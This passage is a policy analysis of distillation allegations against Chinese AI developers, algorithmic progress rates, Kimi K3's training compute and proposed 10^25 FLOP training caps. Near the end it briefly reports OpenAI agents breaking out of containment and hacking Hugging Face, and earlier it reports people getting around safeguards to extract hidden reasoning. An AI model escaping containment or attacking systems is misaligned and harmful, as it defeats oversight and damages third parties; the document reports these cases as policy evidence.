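| Starting model | 55.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
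| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. Reinforcement learning gives the model one reward for an answer of thousands of tokens, while distillation gives it a training signal from the teacher on every token. Alibaba also reports that the model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 questions in at least one of 64 attempts both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after distillation. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the difference is one question, which is weak evidence for Alibaba's suggestion that distillation expands what the model can do.

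The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model. Distillation saves this much only for developers who already have a better model to distill from, and Alibaba had to train its largest Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-V4's teachers were its own specialist versions, more than ten of them, which DeepSeek merged by on-policy distillation with the loss

loss = Σ wᵢ D(student ‖ specialist i)

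The weights wᵢ reflect each specialist's importance, and the student learns mainly from the one that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem. This method replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on several kinds of task together that DeepSeek used for V3.2. DeepSeek says the new method largely avoids the loss of ability that often comes from mixing tasks in that stage or from averaging the specialists' parameters.

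Earlier systems usually compared student and teacher only on the token the student had written, which takes little compute but gives noisy corrections. DeepSeek compared their probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 possible tokens. Storing that many probabilities from every teacher would take too much space, so its software stores the much shorter list of numbers from each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

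No specialist model had more pretraining than the final model, so this kind of distillation transfers ability between a company's own models and doesn't require a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The dispute is about distillation from other companies' models.

### The allegations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made larger claims about more companies.

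| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These counts can't be converted into amounts of training text, because an exchange could be a long piece of reasoning, a grade for another model's answer or help with programming. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a rubric and to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, got Claude's answers without querying it,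 by buying transcripts from vendors.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept copies for training. If so, anyone who tested their models through the companies' own services at the time may partly have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

OpenAI's accusations are older. According to CyberScoop, an unnamed OpenAI executive told a House committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge to the House in February 2026, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* then described an attempt, first seen in early July 2026, to make its models reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. OpenAI linked part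 of this to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They date DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024 and list Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models among the targets, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also say that the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of distilled data. That is a weak objection to the figure, because such data is cheap. At $15 per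 million tokens, 150,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $22,500. A more serious question is whether the data made V3 much better.

### What the developers say

DeepSeek has admitted that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's pretraining text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also told the reviewers of the R1 paper at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This conflicts with the allegation that DeepSeek employees extracted OpenAI's reasoning, unless they did so for another purpose or for a later model.

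The companies have said little publicly about the newer accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated with commentary by CSET, China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times. Some independent researchers also doubted the charge against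 Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Anthropic's account is detailed enough to take seriously. Anthropic says it matched request data, payment methods and internet addresses to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. But outsiders can't inspect those logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Several of the companies probably collected closed models' answers on a large scale, but nobody outside them knows how much of that material went into which model or how much it helped.

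### What the dates rule out

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, so the 12.1 million reported exchanges from July can't have contributed to the version that CAISI tested. Before April, Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, though others may have gone undetected or involved other companies' models.

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B in February, so the 151 million exchanges from May to July could only have helped later models.

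The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In the developers' published results, K2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 25 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. Copying GPT-4o's answers can't explain a lead that large, though GPT-4o could still have helped with ordinary conversation or with grading. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot must have added any Fable 5 data late in training.

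### If nothing above the line had existed

One measure of how much these models depend on stronger ones is how much worse they would do on held-out tests if no model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had ever existed. The developer would have the same staff, chips, FLOP and human-written text, but would lose everything the stronger models wrote, graded or helped to program, including their text on the public web. It could still use teacher models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less, including its own specialist models.

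Besides the fraudulent accounts, this removes the GPT-4 answers that V3 saw on ordinary web pages, although some of the OpenAI text it saw probably came from GPT-3.5, which was itself likely trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek might also have been slower to try large-scale reinforcement learning if OpenAI had not shown with o1, four months before R1, that long reasoning worked. If o1 depended on a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the idea might have come later without that model, although copying an idea is not distillation.

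R1-Zero is the best evidence that a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP can become much stronger without a teacher above that threshold. It gained 62 points on AIME through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without reasoning written by another model. The evidence is imperfect because reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, and R1-Zero's base model, V3, was pretrained on text that included OpenAI's answers and a great deal of worked reasoning. Distillation within Qwen3 and V4 also used only teachers below the threshold or close to it. Even weaker models can rewrite pretraining text, since Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues found that small models did it about as well as large ones.

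Other evidence suggests that stronger models contributed more. The experiments with R1 and Qwen3 show how much faster a model improves when it has a better one to learn from, and for a developer training near 10^25 FLOP, the better model is often a closed one trained with more compute. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in reasoning, coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gives no scores. The companies kept collecting the data, which also suggests that it was useful, but answers this cheap are worth collecting even for a small gain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That would make future models weaker, but it doesn't show how much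 past ones gained.

A direct test would pretrain two models at V3's scale, one only on text from before GPT-4, and give both the same post-training without any closed model's help. No one has published such an experiment. On present evidence, V3 and R1 would probably have been only somewhat weaker in mathematics and competitive programming without that help. The models of 2026 might have lost more, especially in long tasks with software tools, where checking the work is slow and good examples are scarce. Anthropic says these are also the abilities the companies targeted most.

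## How the ability that fits under the line rises with time

Sparse experts, newer optimisers and better training text all let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations, and researchers find more such savings every year. The strongest model that fits under 10^25 FLOP is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023. This trend is called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually express it as a yearly compute multiplier, *m*. An ability that takes *C* FLOP to reach today will take

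C / m^t

after *t* years. If *m* is 6, an ability that takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP this year will take 10^24 next year.

### The estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the multiplier at about 6. They first needed a scale that covers several years of models, because a test hard enough for today's models gives older ones zero, and a test that suited the older ones gives today's nearly full marks. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a formula like CAISI's, but for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

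score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − δ))

As before, θ is ability, δ is difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The next step relates ability to training compute *F*:

θ = k ln F + b

*k* measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* requires models of several sizes built with one recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's, and their average *k* was 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. With *k* fixed, Ho and colleagues calculated *b* for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. That yearly rise adds as much ability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

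The result depends heavily on which family supplies *k*.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The full range is 1 to 50, and the top half comes entirely from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family's value but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be 4 or 5.

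At constant training compute, ability rises by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). It rises faster at the frontier, by 0.55 units a year, because developers there also increase their compute. A jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years at constant compute and just under two at the frontier. If both trends continued, a developer that never exceeded 10^25 FLOP would keep improving, but its lag behind the frontier would grow by five or six months every year.

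### What pushes the estimate up or down

Reasoning training accounts for much of the recent progress. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model. A limit on training compute does not include the extra compute these models use to answer, so their full gain in ability counts as progress under the limit.

It may not happen again, though. Ho and colleagues find that frontier ability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. If larger training runs supplied about 0.25 units a year in both periods, algorithmic progress was a little under twofold a year in the first period and about thirteenfold a year in the second. This calculation is rough, and their method for finding such breaks found ones that weren't there in 38% of tests on simulated data. Still, sixfold a year looks more like an average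 of a slow period and a fast one than a steady rate.

Training aimed at benchmarks probably makes the estimate too high. If developers train on more test-like material every year, scores rise faster than ability. Ho and colleagues also say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning training helps most.

Distillation could bias the estimate either way. Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled, because a student's training compute doesn't include its teacher's. Any distilled models they didn't know about are still in the data and inflate the multiplier. But a developer that has a strong teacher can improve faster than an estimate that excludes distilled models would predict.

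Errors in the compute figures may make the estimate too low. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders had overestimated the training compute of recent Claude models. If they made the same mistake with other recent closed models, those models used better methods than the data indicate. The estimate also predates early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster, although more compute could explain some of the faster fall.

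Ho and colleagues get a higher figure, about 9 with a range of 3 to 40, when they follow the models with the best methods (the highest *b*) instead of the most capable ones. This figure is more relevant under a fixed compute limit, since a developer at the limit would want the most efficient recipe available. But picking the highest *b* at each date also tends to pick models with underestimated compute.

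Their formula also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale. They suspect it might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but didn't have enough data to test this.

### V4-Flash against V3.2

Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these problems, because the same people test both in the same way. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the pretrained V4-Flash beat the pretrained V3.2 on most benchmarks. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while V3.2 took at least 3.3 × 10^24, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. V4-Flash is also less than half the size, with 284 billion total parameters to V3.2's 671 billion.

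This gives a multiplier of about 1.3 over the 16 months between V3 and V4-Flash, or 1.2 a year. The true figure is higher, because V4-Flash came out ahead in the comparison. DeepSeek also overtrained V4-Flash much more heavily than V3, and overtraining uses training compute less efficiently. According to the loss formula Sarkar and colleagues fitted to sparse models, a model of V4-Flash's shape built with the older methods would need about 1.9 times V4-Flash's compute to match V3, which is a multiplier of 1.6 a year.

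The comparison doesn't establish a rate close to sixfold a year, and V4-Flash's losses to V3.2 in programming and competition mathematics suggest that DeepSeek's pretraining methods improved more slowly than that. At sixfold a year, the multiplier over 16 months would be 11, and V4-Flash would be as good as a model trained with V3's methods on 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times V3's compute. Nobody has trained such a model, but it would presumably beat V3.2 on almost everything. However, V4-Flash's small size may partly explain its losses to V3.2.

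Comparisons between companies can be far more misleading. If DeepSeek-V3's compute advantage over Llama 3.1-405B came entirely from the five months between their releases, it would imply progress of about 350-fold a year. Most of the advantage must instead come from a difference in recipe that already existed, since Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model and V3 is a sparse one.

### A projection

The wait until an ability fits under 10^25 FLOP is

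months = 12 × ln(C / 10^25) / ln m

where *C* is the compute it takes today.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 37 months | 23 months | 19 months |
| 10^27 | 50 months | 31 months | 25 months |

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^25 line in early 2028 if the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, or around the start of 2029 if it falls by a factor of three.

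The accuracy of these dates depends on *C*, which must be the least compute that today's best methods need, not the amount a particular model used. For example, starting from the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, the formula at sixfold a year predicts that an equally good model will fit under 10^25 FLOP after nine months. DeepSeek released one after five months, using only a third of the 10^25 FLOP limit.

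The projection also assumes that developers below the line know the best methods, some of which are trade secrets, and that the compute needed for every ability falls at the same rate. It probably falls more slowly for factual recall than for reasoning, because a small model has less room to store facts.

The hardest assumption to judge is that progress would continue at the same pace if nobody could train above 10^25 FLOP. Much of it would continue, since a cap wouldn't have stopped the published experiments on sparsity and the Muon optimiser, which used about 10^22 FLOP or less per model. But researchers learn from large runs which techniques keep working at scale, and they use the resulting models to train smaller ones, generate training text and help with code. If a cap halved the number of doublings a year, a sixfold gain would become 2.4-fold and the 15-month wait would become 31 months.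 A cap would also give the best-funded laboratories a stronger reason to work on efficiency, which might offset some of the slowdown.

### Kimi K3 and the case for larger runs

Moonshot has argued that better methods are not enough without larger pretraining runs. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Kimi K2, released a year earlier, has about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

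According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open-weight developers improved their post-training quickly, but most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expects that if they all keep refining post-training on base models of similar size, their results will converge while the best closed models pull further ahead. The report contrasts K3 with DeepSeek-V4, whose designers concentrated on processing very long texts more efficiently.

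Moonshot improved its methods as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, claims about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", meaning roughly that K3 gets as much from a given amount of compute as K2 would from 2.5 times as much. Moonshot credits several changes together:

- Three-quarters of the attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token.
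- Layers can draw directly on the output of much earlier ones.
- The experts are sparser than K2's, with 16 of 896 active for each token.
- The training data and settings are better.

The 2.5-fold figure comes from comparing the two models' scaling-law curves, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report. It is Moonshot's own measurement and covers only pretraining, but it is probably the most direct evidence of one developer's yearly progress near this scale. At 2.5-fold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take 30 months to fit under 10^25, though post-training would shorten that time.

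### How much compute K3 took

K3 reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 / (6 × 104.2 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

Moonshot has not published the number of tokens used to train Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that Moonshot has not disclosed the chips or chip-hours for the main pretraining run either, so the training compute cannot be calculated from tokens or from chip-hours. The table gives estimates based on other models' training.

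| Assumption about K3's training text | Tokens (trillions) | Pretraining compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| As many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 21 |
| As many tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 | 31 |

K3 very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Even the estimate in the first row would reach that threshold with only another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of attention and post-training, and Moonshot had already trained K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens in total. K3's training compute seems most likely to be between 2 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

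If so, K3 used seven to ten times as much pretraining compute as K2, and this contributed more to its improvement than the 2.5-fold efficiency gain Moonshot got from a year of better methods. Even if K3's pretraining had stopped at exactly 10^25 FLOP, it would have used 3.3 times K2's compute.

### K3 and the models below the line

The most useful comparison is with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out about a month before K3. GLM-5.2 is probably under the line, if Zhipu built it on GLM-5's base model. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the first row, and Moonshot's announcement cites the other two.

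| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo) | 1514 | 1668 | 1760 |
| AA-Briefcase (agent tasks, Elo) | 1260 | 1548 | 1583 |

K3 closed about two-thirds of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 on the index, and nearly all of it on AA-Briefcase. On the usual Elo scale, K3's 288-point lead over GLM-5.2 means it would win about 84% of direct comparisons. In Moonshot's own table, K3 scores 93.5 to GLM-5.2's 91.2 on graduate science questions, but 42 to 13 on SWE Marathon, a software engineering test.

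On the comparison site Arena, users' votes also placed K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 for text and above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

K3's advantage widened on the October version of the index, which includes private questions and long tasks. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash by 14 points. Scale seems to help most with work that public benchmarks measure worst. Compute may not explain the whole difference, because the companies' post-training differs and US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's outputs.

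Other results are less favourable to Moonshot's argument. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Open models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag shrank during the period in which Moonshot says neglected pretraining was holding them back. The institute did find a somewhat longer lag on long hacking exercises. K3 didn't clearly shorten the lag, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says its cyber results fit the same pattern. CAISI's own estimate of K3's cyber ability is uncertain because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

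Small models have also kept improving since K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model, unconnected to Kimi K2, with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It would need more than 72 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is almost certainly below the line. Its developers report that in November it was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agent and coding benchmarks, and that it beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks. It was much weaker on expert-level science.

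K3 offers a fairly early test of the projection. If K3 took 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP should match it between December 2026 and February or March 2027. At Moonshot's own rate of 2.5-fold a year, this should happen between about April and October 2027. The comparison should use private tests of long tasks, where K3's lead is largest.

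## What these models imply for a 10^25 FLOP cap

A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would very probably have stopped Moonshot from training Kimi K3 as it did, but it would hardly have affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leaving out a tenth of V4-Pro's pretraining text would have reduced its pretraining compute to between 9.1 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with some room left for post-training. This would have raised the model's loss by only about 0.003, according to the loss formula that Sarkar and colleagues fitted to sparse models.

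A cap that allows models this strong might be attractive, because people could still use AI for most of what they use it for now. It might also be pointless if such models are already dangerous or soon will be.

### Who proposes a cap, and at what level

The strictest published cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. MIRI's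 *Summary* (2026) compares the treaty with nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for keeping AI short of general human-level intelligence and superintelligence. In its example, the US government tells companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP and to register any run above 10^25. The government also caps the speed at which anyone may run a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

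*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and lists the limits that four of them set. One, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the cap at 10^25 FLOP. Another, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (apparently *A Narrow Path*), sets it at 10^27.

| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | V4-Pro's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | about 10 times the limit |
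| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | about equal to the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | about 1% of the limit |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | about 1% of the limit |

Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier drafted *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision is a ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws. The two caps at 10^27 FLOP are exceptions, since they are a hundred times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

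MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid nearly every model discussed so far. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and both Llama 4 models exceeded it, and DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, took about that much. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as "only slightly above" their limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will make a 10^24 FLOP model stronger by the time a treaty takes effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

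### Two arguments from the same models

Someone who thinks a 10^25 cap would cost little can argue as follows:

1. The best models trained with under 10^25 FLOP do most useful work nearly as well as frontier models.
2. Developers could go on building such models even if nobody trained larger ones.
3. Methods keep improving, so under a fixed cap these models would get better every year.
4. People would therefore lose little of value.

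Someone who thinks the cap would protect little can start from the same models:

1. The best models trained with under 10^25 FLOP are close to the frontier in general ability.
2. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, rise with general ability.
3. Developers could go on building such models even if nobody trained larger ones.
4. Methods keep improving, so under a fixed cap these models would get more dangerous every year.
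5. The cap would therefore prevent little harm.

Both arguments could be right, and a cap that sacrificed little useful ability and provided little protection would not matter much. If capped models fell far behind the frontier, both arguments would be wrong, and the cap would sacrifice a lot of useful ability but also provide a lot of protection. A cap can provide that protection without sacrificing much useful ability only if dangerous abilities take more compute than useful ones. The premise that danger rises with general ability is therefore the most important one to test.

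### Closeness and teachers

How much people would lose under the cap depends on what they use AI for. CAISI found V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier on average, but the model tied with frontier models in school-level mathematics and trailed by 34 points on a private software test. The cap would hardly affect a student who wants a problem explained, but a company that gives agents long software projects would notice it immediately.

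The cap would also take nothing away at first, because Scher and colleagues would restrict the training of new models but let people keep using today's AI. The loss would be the better models that nobody would build, and it would grow each year for as long as larger training runs would have improved on smaller ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives AI's benefits as one reason not to stop development, and he thinks these include faster progress in medicine. He also thinks that a halt is infeasible and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

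A cap would also leave in use any dangerous model trained before it came into force. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before such a model exists, since controlling how people run a model would take much more intrusive inspection than controlling how they train one.

Developers could also keep training new models on the outputs of existing ones. It is uncertain how well V3 or V4-Pro would have done without any stronger model to learn from, but under a cap adopted now, developers could still buy outputs from the Claude and GPT models that companies had already trained. The supply of stronger models to learn from would stop growing, so the effect on capped models would appear gradually, as they caught up with the existing ones.

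### Whether danger follows general ability

The best public evidence on misuse of a model near the 10^25 FLOP cap is CAISI's cyber test of V4-Pro. The test used 285 difficult hacking exercises from a training platform run by Arizona State University. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro would solve 32% of them, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

Converting CAISI's scores to odds makes it possible to compare the size of this gap with the gaps in other fields.

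| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ V4-Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 32% | 71% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 44% | 78% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | 4.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 1.3 |

A cap that holds back hacking will probably hold back programming too, because the two draw on much the same skills. V4-Pro is much further behind in hacking than in science, which is some evidence that a cap could block dangerous abilities and spare useful ones. But it is almost as far behind in software engineering, one of these models' most valuable uses. A cap would leave mostly intact the uses where V4-Pro is already close to the frontier, such as answering science questions.

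V4-Pro's lag is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An ability that was dangerous in a frontier model is just as dangerous when a capped model gains it eight months later, unless people have used the time to prepare, for example by finding and fixing the flaws such a model could exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute put V4-Pro's lag on cyber tasks at only four to seven months. V4-Pro is also open-weight, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

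There seems to be no public test of V4-Pro for biological weapons misuse, and CAISI's report doesn't include one. V4-Pro did slightly better overall than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, which includes some research-level biology problems. But that test measures scientific reasoning, not whether the model would refuse a dangerous request or could guide an untrained person through laboratory work. If the danger depends mostly on scientific knowledge and reasoning, a cap would protect less against biological misuse than against hacking, because V4-Pro is much closer to the frontier in science than in hacking.

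Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with compute well below any general threshold could pose significant risks, and they would leave some of these models to separate rules. A 10^25 FLOP cap, for example, would not restrict a specialised biology model trained with a thousandth of that compute.

An incident in California suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high to catch every model capable of serious harm. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blames the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP, IT之家 reports. If he is right, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP was capable of the hack, but OpenAI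 has not said whether its training took more or less than 10^25.

### A fixed number and improving methods

Better training methods make a fixed cap less restrictive and less protective at the same rate. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After two years, a 10^25 FLOP cap would permit abilities that take 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

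Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, and members of the coalition would stop research into better general-purpose AI methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a compute limit would eventually fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

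For this reason, DeepSeek is a weaker objection to their proposal than to a plain cap. DeepSeek's success shows that methods matter as much as compute, as Scher and colleagues also say. But much of DeepSeek's gain came from many modest improvements to experts, number formats, attention and data. A research ban would have to stop work on such improvements, which researchers can test in runs far too small to need approval.

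A defender of a plain cap can reply that it would still slow the strongest systems. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that methods available since Claude Fable 5's pretraining are about three times as efficient. On that estimate, a model of that strength would now take about 10^26 FLOP, down from 3 × 10^26 but still ten times the proposed cap, and a stronger model would take more. At the rates of progress estimated earlier, developers who obeyed the cap would need roughly one to two more years to build a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.

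The value of such a delay depends on how people use it. Larsen and Dean, who propose a different kind of limit, think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up a more durable agreement. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

### Filters, thresholds and Anthropic's 10^25

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They accept that a regulator may impose precautions based on compute alone, but only if it can remove them when they prove unnecessary. A permanent ban on training fails that condition, because nobody can test an untrained model to find out whether the ban was needed. MIRI's draft treaty partly meets the condition, because its technical body could approve runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

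In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that any compute threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what a threshold is for, and that better measures, such as tests of a model's abilities, come too late or are too hard to make. Their argument defends the AI Act's threshold well but does little to justify a cap.

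Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, recommends 10^25 FLOP as a threshold that triggers duties, not as a ban. A company would have to test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research), hire independent evaluators, publish the results and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should also have the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

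The rules would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most small developers would therefore have no new duties, which answers much of David Sacks's objection about the burden on smaller companies.

The size test might also exempt V4-Pro. When V3 was new, Nathan Lambert roughly estimated that DeepSeek spent about $500 million a year, half of Anthropic's spending limit. Unless DeepSeek has since grown a great deal, it could train a model well above 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights without having any obligations to the regulator. The AI Act's 10^25 presumption has no such exemption.

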